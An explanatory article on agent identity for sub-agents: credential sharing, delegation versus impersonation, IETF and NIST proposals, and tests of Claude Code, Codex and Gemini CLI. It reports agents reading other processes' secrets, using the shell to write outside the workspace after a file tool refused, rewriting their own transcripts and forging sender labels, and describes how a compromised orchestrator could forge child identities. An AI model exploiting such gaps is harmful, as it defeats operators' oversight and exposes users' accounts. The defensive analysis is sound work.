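# Whether sub-agents spawned by an AI agent get their own identity or act under their parent's

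## What a sub-agent is and what it means to have an identity

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out through other systems, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service. An agent can split a large task and start other agents to do the parts. An agent that another agent starts at run time is a sub-agent, or child. The agent that starts it and uses its results is the orchestrator, or parent.

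Sub-agents often need access to the same outside systems as their parents, and somebody has to decide whose identity they use. A sub-agent can use its parent's credentials, in which case the records of the mailbox or database show only the parent. It can also have its own identity, linked to the parent's but with less authority. The choice determines whether anyone can later tell which agent did what, and it can limit the damage when a sub-agent goes wrong.

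### How an orchestrator starts a sub-agent

In Anthropic's developer kit for its Claude models, the parent starts a child by calling a tool and passing it a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the child has its own instructions and tool definitions but normally sees none of the parent's conversation. The parent must therefore include in the prompt any file path, error message or earlier decision the child needs. The child may open dozens of files, but only its final message goes back to the parent. A variant called a fork starts with a copy of the parent's whole conversation. By default, the parent keeps working while the child runs and receives the child's final message in a later turn.

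OpenAI's coding agent Codex follows much the same pattern. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex starts several children in parallel, waits for all the results and combines them in one response. Codex starts children only when the user asks for them, and by default those children can't start their own. Claude, however, decides when to start children and how many, up to a default of 20 at once and three layers below the main agent. One request can therefore grow into a tree of agents that no person chose individually. If those agents are to have identities, software has to create the identities as each agent starts, because no administrator will be there to set up the accounts.

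Google's *Introduction to A2A* distinguishes local sub-agents from remote agents. Local sub-agents run inside the parent's application process, like modules of a single program. Remote agents run as separate services and communicate over a network. A remote agent may be on the same machine as its parent or a different one, and another team or company may operate it. A2A, short for Agent2Agent, is a protocol for messages between such agents. Microsoft's documentation makes nearly the same distinction. It recommends treating agents in one process as tools and using A2A for calls that cross a process, service or organizational boundary.

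Where a sub-agent runs affects what its identity can achieve. Google lists direct access to the parent's memory as a reason to keep a sub-agent local, but that access also lets the sub-agent reach any key stored there, even if it has its own identity. A sub-agent in a separate process can inherit the parent's keys when it starts, for example through environment variables, but an operator can leave them out. A sub-agent on another company's machine inherits nothing automatically, so it uses either a credential the parent sends or whatever its own platform provides.

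### An example: checking invoices

Alice asks an orchestrator, P, to check supplier invoices and prepare payments. P may read the mailbox, read the ledger, draft payments and release payments, and its credential is valid for 8 hours. P starts three sub-agents: a mail reader, R, to find the invoices; a ledger matcher, M, to compare them with the company's records; and a payment drafter, W, to prepare the transfers. Some invoices are in foreign currencies, so M starts a currency checker, C, which runs on another vendor's platform.

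| Agent | Works for | Read mailbox | Read ledger | Draft payments | Release payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, orchestrator | Alice | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| R, mail reader | P | needs | no | no | no |
| M, ledger matcher | P | no | needs | no | no |
| W, payment drafter | P | no | no | needs | no |
| C, currency checker | M | no | no | no | no |

M does not need access to the mailbox, because P can copy R's list of invoices into M's prompt. C needs none of the four permissions, because it can do its work with just an amount, a currency and a date. No child needs to release payments.

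Security guidance already treats this kind of setting as a risk. The trade publication Enterprise Security Tech describes scenarios where compromised agents with excessive permissions approve payments and still look legitimate in the audit logs.

### Identifiers, credentials and issuers

Identity terms vary between documents. The digital identity *Glossary* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that many of its terms lack a single, consistent definition. A few distinctions are still stable enough to use.

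An identifier is a name that picks out one party, such as a username or an agent number, but it proves nothing by itself. Anthropic's kit gives most sub-agents an agent ID, which a developer can use inside the session to see which sub-agent produced a message or to resume that sub-agent later. A company ledger outside the session can't check the ID, because it is just a plain string.

A credential is what a party presents to prove its identity or its right to act: a key, a certificate or a token. Two separate checks follow:

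- Authentication establishes who the party is.
- Authorization settles what that party may do.

When M requests ledger entries, the ledger has to authenticate the request and then check whether the requester may read those entries. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper published by the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, frames the authorization question as whether this agent may perform this action, on behalf of this entity, at this time. For an agent that works for a person, the paper identifies two things to authenticate, the agent software and the user who granted it specific permissions. A sub-agent also has a parent between it and the user, and the ledger may need information about that parent too.

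The issuer is the service that creates credentials and whose signature others check. In OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to someone's data, the authorization server does this job. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, describe the sequence:

1. The software asks the owner of the data for permission.
2. It takes the owner's grant to the authorization server.
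3. The authorization server returns an access token.
4. The software presents the token to the server that holds the data, which validates it and answers the request.

The software never needs the owner's password. Systems that accept identities from the same issuer form a trust domain. Alice's mailbox, ledger and payment system may well be in the same trust domain, while C's vendor probably has its own.

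Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which Jones and Hardt define as tokens that any holder can use in every way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A cinema ticket works the same way. If P gives R its bearer token, R can do everything with it that P can. The ledger can confirm that the token is genuine and still valid, but it cannot identify the presenter from it, even if the token contains a name, because the name is that of the party that first received it. Other tokens work only with a private key, so a copy of the token alone is useless.

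### Delegation and impersonation

A party can act for another under its own name (delegation) or under the other's name (impersonation). *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al.), the standard for trading one token for another, uses these terms.

Suppose M reads the ledger on P's behalf. If M impersonates P, it presents a credential that identifies P, and the ledger cannot distinguish it from P. Someone in the identity system may know about the impersonation, but the standard does not require it. If P delegates to M, M keeps its own identity and the ledger can identify it as P's representative. A delegation token typically identifies both P and M.

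An impersonating party can still have limited access. Jones and colleagues note that its token may have a narrow scope, a short life or permission for a single use. P could obtain a token in its own name that allows ledger reading for five minutes, and give it to M. This would greatly reduce the damage M could do, but the ledger's log would still attribute M's requests to P. Conversely, an agent with its own identity can have far more authority than its job requires. Designers therefore need to make separate decisions about a child's identity and its authority.

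Agents today commonly impersonate their users. South reports that services often log an agent's call as if the user had made it, so investigators cannot tell the two apart afterwards. South proposes a token that identifies both the user and the agent. The same problem arises between an agent and its sub-agents.

### Shared, derived and unlinked identity

Under a **shared identity**, the sub-agent acts with its parent's identifier and credentials, which is called impersonation in the OAuth standard. Coding agents come close to this by default. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a sub-agent inherits the main conversation's permission mode unless its definition sets another, and it can reuse the parent's open connection to a tool server. Codex sub-agents inherit the user's current sandbox policy, which limits what they can do on the machine. In both products, developers can still restrict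 a sub-agent's tools, for instance by giving a code reviewer read-only access. These restrictions apply inside the agent software and do not give outside services a separate identifier to check.

A **derived identity** is an identifier and credential for one sub-agent, verifiably linked to its parent and carrying no more authority than the parent has. The ledger can verify the link without relying on M, typically by checking an issuer's signature. The nearest model in South's paper is the "delegated user sub-identity", which derives an agent's identity from a user's session and keeps the two distinct. A sub-agent's derived identity extends this idea from the agent to its child. The standards are still in progress. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocols, has a working-group draft on agent authentication that replaced an earlier draft by Kasselman, Lombardo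 and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*.

An **unlinked identity** is a separate account with no verifiable link to the parent or to the user behind the task. An administrator might create a standing account for ledger matching and let M log in with it. The ledger could then distinguish M's requests from P's, but it could not connect M's requests to Alice's task. The account might also keep working after P's credential expires. South describes how such accounts can multiply. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools, adopted a method that let any client register itself and obtain credentials. The paper calls this a critical security flaw because it produces large numbers of clients with no link to a developer, an organization or any other accountable party.

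If M shares P's identity, the ledger's log contains P's name after M reads an entry. If M has a derived identity, the log can contain M's name together with P's and Alice's. If M has an unlinked identity, the log contains an account name, and an investigator has to find out from other records why that account was active.

### NIST's objection to credential sharing

In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post published on August 27, 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue against giving agents other people's credentials and call credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts". They argue that it weakens accountability, because an organization has to verify both who is attempting a transaction and what that party may do, and a shared credential undermines the first check. They are particularly concerned about financial transactions and the sharing of health information, where a party must not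 be able to deny later what it did. They want every agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to be bound to the user or system that operates it. They also warn that long-lived keys and bearer tokens do not prove identity, and that short-lived agents need short-lived credentials.

The post is about agents in general and never mentions sub-agents. It does object to sharing credentials "between humans or agents", which would include P handing its token to R, but it mainly argues against a person lending a credential to an agent. The argument also applies well to M if the ledger's owner needs to know which agent read an entry. It is weaker for a helper that runs for a few seconds inside P's own process. There, the same company operates both, and P's software can record which child made each call, though that record is only as reliable as P.

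The proposed binding also leaves open whether M's identity points to P, which started it, to Alice, who asked for the work, or to the company that runs both. An earlier NIST paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), came closer to this question by asking the public whether the data describing an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project proposed in the NIST paper concentrates on agents inside enterprises and sets aside external agents from untrusted sources. R, M and W fit that scope, but C may not, since it runs on a platform that Alice's company does not control.

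## Sub-agents that use their parent's credentials

R, M and W all run on systems that Alice's company controls. In most current products they would act with P's credentials, often without anyone deciding that they should. The child gets its parent's authority because of where it runs and how the software starts it.

### How a child comes to hold its parent's authority

In the simplest case, the sub-agent runs in the same process as its parent, as it does in the agent runtime ZeroClaw. According to ZeroClaw's *SubAgents* guide, the child keeps the parent's agent identifier, security policy and secret store, and the parent waits until the child has finished. The parent doesn't have to pass any credentials to the child, because both run in one program that already holds them.

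A child can also use a credential without holding it. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes an option that lets a Claude Code child reuse its parent's connection to a tool server. R could then read the mailbox over P's connection without ever having access to P's token. The mailbox would still log the requests under P's name.

A sub-agent in a separate process can inherit keys through files as well as environment variables. A process running under the same user account can open that user's files, such as `.netrc`, where command-line programs look up login names and passwords. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) compared coding agents with operating systems, mechanism by mechanism, and found no credential isolation inside the agents. Sub-agents, tool processes and MCP servers all inherit the credentials in the agent's environment and configuration files.

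P can also copy its token into the child's prompt. This works even if the child runs on another machine, but it puts the token into the model's input and probably into the child's session transcript. When Li and colleagues had agents fetch a web page, the page's content was still in the transcript after the task in all 15 runs, and a token in a prompt would probably remain there too.

According to its *Sub-agents* documentation, OpenClaw, an agent that people operate through chat services, runs each sub-agent under a configured agent and loads that agent's logins. It then adds the main agent's logins as a fallback, and the sub-agent's own logins take precedence where the two conflict. Fully isolated logins are "not supported yet", so giving a sub-agent its own login does not remove its access to the main agent's logins.

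### Permission inheritance in three coding agents

In tests published in October 2026, Li and colleagues examined what the harnesses of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI enforce, because documentation can't show whether a product enforces a limit. A harness is the software around the model that carries out its tool calls.

Each run started in a fresh container with no route to the internet. For the inheritance test, the researchers replaced the model with a script that issued the product's own tool calls, so that a cautious model could not make a weak harness look strong. The script had a child try to write a file outside the workspace, the folder where the agent is supposed to work, and the researchers compared the outcome with what the parent could do. They checked the files in the container to see whether the write had succeeded, because a tool's report of success or failure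 can be wrong.

The tests covered three products, each in three permission modes: the default, a mode that accepts file edits, and a bypass mode that drops most checks. Each of the nine combinations had five runs. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could write outside the workspace if and only if its parent could.

The figure of 45 counts cases where parent and child got the same result. A sandbox or approval prompt that stopped the parent also stopped the child, so starting a child did not get around the parent's limits. But no child had less authority than its parent.

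The sample is also smaller than the number of runs suggests. Scripted runs are deterministic, so the test amounts to nine configurations checked five times each. The researchers note that five successes out of five are statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, and they don't claim that the result always holds. They measured only one action, a file write on the same machine, so the test doesn't directly show what would happen with a mailbox or a ledger.

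The result seems to conflict with Anthropic's own description, in which each Claude Code sub-agent has "independent permissions". The detailed rules on the same page remove most of the conflict:

- If the parent is in bypass mode, edit-accepting mode or auto mode (where a classifier reviews actions), the child runs in the same mode. Claude Code ignores any mode that the child's definition sets.
- If the parent is in the default mode, the child's definition can set another mode, but it can't set bypass.
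- If the definition sets no mode, the child inherits the parent's.

A child's own setting therefore has no effect in two of the three modes the researchers tested. In the third, the setting has an effect only if a developer has written one. "Independent" is accurate in the narrower sense that each child can have its own list of tools and sometimes its own mode.

That independence can also make a child less restricted than its parent. A parent in the default mode asks before it edits a file, while a child whose definition sets the edit-accepting mode edits files without asking if they are in the working directory or a folder the user has added. This difference probably wouldn't have shown up in the experiment, because the test file was outside those folders.

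Codex has a similar rule. OpenAI lets developers mark a custom agent as read-only, but when Codex starts a child, it reapplies the choices the user has made during the session, even if the child's definition sets different defaults. These choices include `--yolo`, which turns off approvals and the sandbox. A reviewer marked read-only can therefore lose that restriction because of a choice the user made earlier for the main agent.

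### What other frameworks pass down

These rules differ between products partly because each vendor writes its own. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents in their July 2026 releases. None of them runs on a general-purpose agent framework, so no one can fix inheritance for all of them in a shared library. Support for sub-agents ranges from none in Aider to sub-agents that can start their own sub-agents in Claude Code.

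The study divides every harness into seven parts. One starts and coordinates sub-agents, and another decides which actions to run, forbid or send to the user for approval. The study does not list issuing identities to sub-agents as a job of any part. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the agents they examined have no identity apart from the user's. A sub-agent in such a product has no separate agent identity to inherit, so it acts as the user.

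ZeroClaw gives its agents identifiers and has working code for giving a child less authority than its parent. According to ZeroClaw Labs' *Module subagent*, the code that starts a child can supply a narrower policy, and ZeroClaw checks that this policy is a subset of the parent's. The check covers allowed commands and folders, spending limits and several other settings. If any setting would give the child more authority than the parent has, ZeroClaw refuses to start the child and reports which setting was at fault.

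However, nothing currently uses this option. According to ZeroClaw's guide, both places in the code that start sub-agents pass an empty set of changes, and operators have no setting for it. Every child therefore receives the parent's full policy. Even a child with a narrower policy would keep its parent's identifier, so an outside service still couldn't tell the two apart.

ZeroClaw has a second tool, `delegate`, which passes a task to a different configured agent. That agent acts under its own identifier and its own policy, which need not be narrower than the caller's. If P delegated a small job to a finance agent with wide access, the log would show the right agent, but the job would run with more authority than it needed.

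A harness could use a still looser inheritance rule and pass down only the parent's prohibitions. If P is barred from releasing payments and must ask before drafting one, W would inherit the ban but not the duty to ask. W's own settings would then determine whether it had less authority than P.

Cloudflare's *Sub-agents* documentation describes a framework that separates children from their parent more thoroughly in other respects. Each child runs on the same machine as its parent but has its own name, its own database and a record of the agents above it. The names work inside Cloudflare's framework, but they are not credentials, and a ledger elsewhere could not use them to verify who sent a request.

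| Product | What a child gets by default | What can narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The parent's permission mode and most of its tools | Tool lists; in some cases a separate mode |
| Codex | The parent's sandbox policy and the user's choices in the session | A read-only setting, unless a choice made in the session replaces it |
| ZeroClaw | The parent's identifier, policy, secrets and spending limits | A subset check that nothing uses yet |
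| OpenClaw | Its configured agent's logins, plus the main agent's | Tool lists and a sandbox, but not the removal of the main agent's logins |

### Restricting tools without issuing an identity

Most of the controls in the table limit which tools a child can call but give outside services no separate identity to check. Suppose P's harness gives M a tool for reading the ledger but none for making payments. The harness won't carry out a payment call from M, but the payment system can't enforce this restriction itself, because every request arrives with P's credential. If M obtained P's token some other way, the payment system would accept M's requests.

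Developers can easily leave a sub-agent with tools it shouldn't have. By default, Claude Code runs a child in the background and therefore removes many of its built-in tools. According to Anthropic, the child keeps every tool that comes from an MCP server, and these are the tools most likely to reach a mailbox, ledger or payment system. To keep the child away from payments, a developer must block the payment server by name or list only the tools the child may use.

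The shell is another gap, because a shell command can write files unless a permission rule or sandbox stops it. Anthropic's documentation nevertheless describes one of its example agents, a research agent with three reading tools and Bash (a command shell), as unable to write files. Li and colleagues found that file checks often apply to one tool but not another. When they let a real model choose its actions, Gemini CLI's agent used the shell to write a file outside the workspace in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

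To address this, Anthropic offers scripts that check each command before it runs. Its example lets a sub-agent query a database but blocks commands that contain words such as "delete" or "update". This is stricter than a tool list, but it depends on the script catching every way to change the database.

Claude Code also comes close to giving a child a credential of its own. A developer can include a tool server in the child's definition. Claude Code connects to the server when the child starts and disconnects when the child finishes, and the parent doesn't get the server's tools. A developer could set up M's server with an account that can only read the ledger. The ledger would then log M's requests under a different name, but that name would have no verifiable link to P or Alice. In the terms of the previous section, this is an unlinked identity.

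### The case for sharing the parent's credentials

Sharing the parent's credentials is probably the right choice for some sub-agents. It needs no issuer, no registration and no cleanup when the child ends, which matters when an agent starts 20 children at once and some last only a few seconds. Sharing can also stop an agent from getting around its limits by starting more children. In ZeroClaw, a child's actions and costs count toward its parent's hourly and daily limits.

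The argument is strongest for a short-lived helper that reads only trusted material and could do no harm with its parent's authority. It is weaker for R, because R reads mail that strangers can send to Alice's company and, with P's credential, can also release payments. Sharing the credential makes the system simpler for the developer but leaves the payment system more exposed.

#### Tasks that fail without credentials

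Sub-agents that start with no credentials often can't finish their work. *P0 Issue* (Brenner Axiom, 2026) describes a small case from February 2026 in which an OpenClaw sub-agent called CodeMonkey could not upload a branch to Codeberg, a code-hosting service, because it lacked the `.netrc` file from the main agent's session. In a second task, a sub-agent's work was lost because its workspace was temporary and it could not upload the result. OpenClaw's merged logins come from its own store, while `.netrc` is in the home directory, which would explain how a sub-agent can have the merged logins but lack `.netrc`.

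Axiom proposed a list of variables and files that a child may inherit from its parent. This is more careful than copying the whole environment, but the list includes the entire `.netrc` file and a password manager's settings and storage location. A child that needed to upload one branch could get access to many other accounts.

The case comes from one operator and concerns two tasks. It shows that CodeMonkey needed a credential for Codeberg, but not that it needed its parent's. A token limited to the repository would have let it upload the branch. But someone, or some software, has to create that token when the child starts. Without such software, sharing the parent's file is the quickest way to finish the task.

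#### Keys that other agents can read

A separate key protects little if the parent and the other children can read it. Li and colleagues also found that, under all three products, a process could read the environment variables of another process running under the same user account. When they asked a real model to read a secret this way, the agent in Codex CLI printed it in all five runs, and the one in Claude Code did so in four. The agent in Gemini CLI masked the secret every time, but the harness didn't force it to.

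If R and W run under the same account, R can therefore probably take W's token. If R can also reach P's token, it can take that too, and giving the children separate keys does not limit the damage. If P's token is stored elsewhere, R gains only the ability to draft payments. Separate keys also give each child its own name in the ledger's log, as long as no child uses another's key.

The objection is correct for agents that share one user account, but it is mainly a reason to separate the agents before giving them keys. An operator can run each child under its own account or in its own container. The operator can also keep the key away from the agents, as the researchers did in their own tests. They gave the API key to a relay outside the container, and the agents sent their requests through it, so an agent could use the model but could not copy the key. R could still misuse whatever the relay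 allows it to do, so the relay would need separate rules for each child.

#### Labels in the parent's own log

A company might let sub-agents share their parent's credentials and rely on its own log to record which sub-agent did what. Labels that identify sub-agents are useful in daily work. Codex, for example, shows users which sub-agent an approval request came from. But OpenAI notes that the nicknames a developer can choose for Codex's sub-agents, such as Atlas or Delta, affect only the display.

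In ZeroClaw, each log line from a child contains the parent's name and a session key. An operator can detect a new child when a new key appears during the parent's turn. ZeroClaw's guide calls this "a thin signal", and its developers plan a clearer record. The ledger's log contains no such key. If R, M and W all act within the same second, an investigator can't reliably match a ledger entry to one of them by time alone. Both logs would need to contain the same request number.

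An agent may also be able to change its own log. Li and colleagues found that, in bypass mode, the agents in Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session transcripts. Gemini CLI's agent could not, but only because an unrelated filter blocked the command. They also had a child put a false sender label into its report to the parent. Claude Code rewrote the label and Gemini CLI marked it as quoted text, but in Codex CLI nothing distinguished it from a real one. They did not test whether the label misled the parent's model.

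They recommend keeping an unalterable record of every tool call outside the agent. With this record and matching request numbers, Alice's company could share P's credential among its children and still find out later that M had read a particular entry. That may be enough for an internal helper. But the ledger couldn't refuse a request from W that it should accept from M, because both would arrive under P's name. And if the ledger belonged to another company, its owner would have to trust the log kept by Alice's company.

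## Issuing a sub-agent its own identity when it is spawned

The ledger can treat M and W differently only if each presents its own credential, issued when the child starts. Most designs for issuing such credentials date from 2026. Many are Internet-Drafts, which are IETF working documents that expire after six months unless someone updates them.

### From the parent's request to expiry

No finished standard covers the whole procedure. Taken together, the drafts give a sequence of seven steps, shown here for M, the ledger matcher:

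1. P asks an issuer for a credential for a new child and names the permission the child needs, here reading the ledger.
2. The issuer checks that P's own credential is genuine and still valid, and that P itself may read the ledger.
3. The issuer gathers evidence about the child's code and surroundings, such as a signature on its program or the container it runs in.
4. The child generates a fresh key pair, keeps the private key and sends the issuer the public one.
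5. The issuer signs a short-lived credential that ties M's identifier to the public key.
6. In the same credential, the issuer records P as M's parent.
7. The credential expires, no later than P's own.

*PEDIGREE* (Rampalli, 2026) describes most of these steps for a parent that issues the child's token itself. The draft is one person's proposal to the IETF and expired in October 2026. The parent first confirms that its own token is current, then chooses a subset of its permissions for the child and signs the child's token. The child's token cannot outlast the parent's. If P is three hours into its 8-hour credential, M can get five hours at most, though a few minutes would probably be enough.

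Step 3 is harder for sub-agents than for other software. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes binding each agent's short-lived identity to verifiable claims, such as the signature of its current code and model, and checking those claims at every critical operation. This would expose an altered agent but would not help much in telling siblings apart. If one coding agent starts R, M and W, all three run the same program and may call the same model, so their signatures match. They differ in their prompts, which P wrote, and in their tool lists.

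Step 4 depends on who generates the key pair. Rampalli lets the parent either generate the child's key or receive it. If P generates it, P can keep a copy of the private key and act as M at any time. The ledger's log would then record P's requests under M's name.

The link in step 6 also needs care, because Rampalli's draft handles it inconsistently. The parent adds its own token's number to the child's list of ancestors, but the rules for checking a token compare that entry with the parent's name. A service that followed the rules literally would reject every child. The error is easy to fix, but it suggests that nobody had tested the text closely.

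A verifiable link can also expose the user. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, warns that the information that services exchange to trust an agent could let them connect one person's activities across unrelated contexts. Rampalli's design carries this risk because a service that checks M's token must also fetch P's, which contains Alice's identifier. The company's own ledger already has that identifier, but an outside exchange-rate service doesn't need it.

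After M finishes, its credential can lapse, but investigators may need its identifier for years. Yaron Sheffer raised this in a June 2026 review of the IETF's main draft on agent identity (reproduced in Bu, 2026, *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*). He wanted the draft to cover how a credential ends, how long a retired agent's identifier should stay on record, and in which registry. The July version still describes only a credential's first issue and renewal.

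### Three possible issuers

#### The parent

A parent that signs its children's credentials needs no network request and can issue them to kinds of children that no administrator foresaw. However, nothing independently checks steps 2 and 3, because P vouches for itself and its children. A compromised P could sign a credential for a "ledger matcher" that runs different code, or for a child that doesn't exist, and give either one all of P's authority.

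P could not give a child authority that P never had, as long as services verify every link in the chain. Rampalli adds a ceiling that the operator sets for all agents, and a service allows an action only if both the parent's grant and the ceiling permit it. The minutes of the July 2026 IETF meeting where Rampalli presented the design mention that a compromised orchestrator can affect the whole chain. Parent-signed credentials only partly reduce that problem, since everything below P still depends on P's signature.

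#### The runtime platform

SPIFFE, a widely used standard for giving running programs verifiable identities, works at the level of the platform, the system that starts processes and containers. As Kasselman and colleagues describe it, a provisioning component collects facts about a program and its environment, checks them against local policy and then issues a short-lived credential.

A compromised P could not get a credential for a child that isn't running, or pass off another program as the matcher. The platform can detect which process started which, so it doesn't have to rely on P to identify M's parent. But P could still start the genuine matcher with a harmful prompt, and the credential would look normal. The platform also can't determine which of P's permissions M needs unless someone has written a policy for M.

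#### A central identity service

*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes a central delegation server that issues a token for every child agent. Each agent authenticates with a short-lived key pair, and the server checks at every step that the child's authority is a strict subset of its parent's. The server also stores the users' credentials. When M needs a ledger entry, it presents its token to the server, which calls the ledger and returns only the answer.

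P can't create a child without the server's knowledge, but it can lie about what the child is. The server can use a key to recognize a returning party, but not to check what code that party runs. A compromised P could generate a key, present it as W's and obtain the right to draft payments under W's name.

Under Sweeney's arrangement, the ledger at Alice's company receives an ordinary request under a stored credential, so the delegation server can distinguish M from W but the ledger can't. The server also becomes the most valuable target in the system, because an attacker who controls it can forge any child identity under any parent and use the stored credentials directly.

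| Issuer | What it can check | What a compromised P could forge | What P could not forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Nothing independently of P | Imaginary children, false names, false claims about code | Authority or lifetime beyond P's own, if services check the chain |
| Runtime platform | The program, its environment and the process that started it | A harmless purpose for a child with a harmful prompt | A child that isn't running, or false code |
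| Central service | P's permissions and the child's key | Extra children whose keys P holds | Authority beyond P's own, or a child missing from the records |

The subset check can detect a child with more authority than its parent, but not one with more than its job requires, no matter who performs the check. Rampalli's rule allows a child to have everything its parent has. Sweeney's strict rule requires the child to lack at least one of its parent's permissions, but P could withhold mailbox access from W and still give W the right to release payments.

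A platform and a central service work better together than either does alone, because the platform can establish what M is and the central service can decide what M may do. The main IETF draft divides the work roughly this way.

### The IETF draft on agents as workloads

In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, treat an AI agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software that has to authenticate to other systems. An agent is specifically a workload that repeatedly interacts with a language model and a set of tools. Existing workload standards should therefore cover most of what agents need, and the draft specifies no new protocol. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, which presents the draft's case to identity specialists, argues that the remaining work is to put existing standards together, which it calls "an assembly gap" rather than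 "a standards gap."

The draft calls the complete set of functions an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which can be one product or several. NIST's second blog post on agent identity, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (October 27, 2026), uses the same term in its title.

Under the draft, every agent must have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as the workload identity exists. It must also have a credential that proves it controls a key. Credentials must have an expiry time and should be short-lived, and the draft rejects static API keys for agents. The agent can then use its workload credential to request access to a particular service from an OAuth authorization server.

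#### Keeping credentials away from the model

The July version also requires that the language model have no access to the agent's credentials. Sheffer had asked for this rule in June, arguing that the model is the part of an agent most vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. Bu supported the request and suggested that a separate component hold the keys, receive limited requests from the model's side and be able to refuse them.

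For sub-agents, the rule means that P cannot copy its token into the child's prompt, one of the shortcuts described earlier. The credential has to go from the issuer to the software that runs the child without appearing in text that either model reads. This makes credentials much harder to steal, but an attacker who controls M's model can still misuse M's access, as with the relay.

#### Adoption and the dispute over definitions

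The IETF's working group on workload identity (WIMSE) discussed whether to adopt the draft at a meeting on June 3, and most speakers were in favour (*WIMSE Interim*, 2026). The chairs announced a call for adoption in July. By September 9 the group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

Some participants doubted the draft's central premise that agents are workloads. According to the July minutes, one person asked whether the draft could separate the two, and another opposed adopting it at that stage because it conflated them. A third did not believe that all agents are workloads and gave the example of software that has only a client ID and a secret.

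The disagreement matters for children that run inside their parent's process. In the July version, Kasselman and colleagues cover an agent that receives a task from another agent, and a tool that is itself an agent behind a network address. They don't mention one agent starting another or cover two agents in one process. M repeatedly calls a model and uses tools, so by the draft's definition it is an agent and needs its own identifier. But if the workload is the process, as it is for much existing software, P and M are one workload with one identifier. Implementers could reasonably choose either reading.

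The draft's access tokens have a related gap, because the draft doesn't require a separate field for a sub-agent's parent. One field identifies the agent, and another identifies the user or system it acts for, which can be another agent. If the first field identifies M, the second can identify either P or Alice. Issuers may add further fields. The draft's minimum audit record has the same two fields, although the draft recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain. At the June meeting, one participant had asked the group to cover chains of several agents.

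### Registration and delay

Sweeney argues that existing standards can't keep up with agents that start on demand. Under OAuth, software is supposed to register before it asks for access, and an agent that has just started has had no chance to. SPIFFE, in Sweeney's account, needs an administrator to set up identities.

This is partly right. Kasselman and colleagues list two ways to avoid advance registration in OAuth. Software can register itself automatically or publish its details at a web address that serves as its client ID. SPIFFE can also issue credentials automatically, but only to children covered by an existing policy. Automatic registration also brings back the untraceable clients that South criticized in MCP. If P registers 20 children for each task and runs 50 tasks a day, the authorization server gains 1,000 clients daily, and most of them are useless within minutes.

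A better approach may be to register the software once and identify each running copy separately. Flanagan reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed this distinction in a joint session at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, because OAuth has not always been clear about whether a client ID refers to a program or to one running instance of it. Alice's company could register "ledger matcher" as a program, and each copy of M could then prove with a fresh key which copy it is. This suits children that a developer has defined in advance, but it is less useful for a child whose role the parent's model makes up during the task.

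Rampalli lets a child agent expected to last less than five minutes skip the registry and use its public key as its identifier, so no one has to assign it a name. An investigator who found such a key in the ledger's log would have to follow the link to P to learn what the child was for.

#### What vendors offer

NIST's August post reported that many technology vendors were building registries, credentials and delegation systems for agents. Some outside services have also begun to accept identities issued by a customer's own platform. Participants in the IETF's June meeting pointed to documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake on workload identity federation, in which a program exchanges its platform's credential for one that the outside service accepts, so it needs no permanent API key for that service. In July, however, a chair of the working group noted that three implementations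 of federation differed and suggested that the group look into it.

Federation can distinguish a sub-agent from its parent only if the platform has issued them separate credentials. If sub-agent M has its own credential, M can exchange it and appear outside the platform under its own name. But if the platform issues one credential for the container where the parent P and all its children run, every child will appear outside as P.

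#### How long issuance takes

Issuing a credential adds time to every spawn. If it takes a fifth of a second, a mail reader that works for ten minutes is hardly affected, but a currency lookup that lasts one second takes 20% longer. The delays add up with depth, since M must have its own credential before it can request one for C. Checking credentials also takes time. Under Rampalli's rules, a service that receives C's token must retrieve and verify the tokens of M and P too, and the Coalition for Secure AI's proposal would require repeating the checks at each critical operation.

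Having the parent sign is probably fastest, because it can happen on the same machine. Sweeney considers such designs but deliberately keeps the server involved at every step, which lets it check each subset itself and revoke a whole branch of agents at once. That seems worth the delay for W, which drafts payments, but not for a child that reformats a date.

### Process isolation

The earlier objection to keys that other agents can read fully applies when a parent and its children run in a single process, because they share memory. M's signature then shows only that something in the process made the request, so M's identity is little more than a label, even if a trusted platform issued the credential.

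In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that even the most capable security tools for agents have this flaw, because they run in the same process as the agents they are meant to control. Their example is Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose documentation describes it as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation." An ordinary operating system doesn't solve the problem either. It can keep one process out of another's memory, but when an agent hands a sub-agent too much authority, it treats the handoff as a normal message between two programs.

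AgentKernel therefore puts a mandatory layer between agents and everything outside them. A remote registry enrols agents and provides their credentials. On each machine, a local kernel handles all of an agent's inputs and outputs, including tasks it passes to other agents, and monitors the processes that its tools start. The parent requests a spawn and the kernel carries it out, much as an operating system starts one program at the request of another. If P's model were compromised, P could still request a child but could not skip the kernel's checks.

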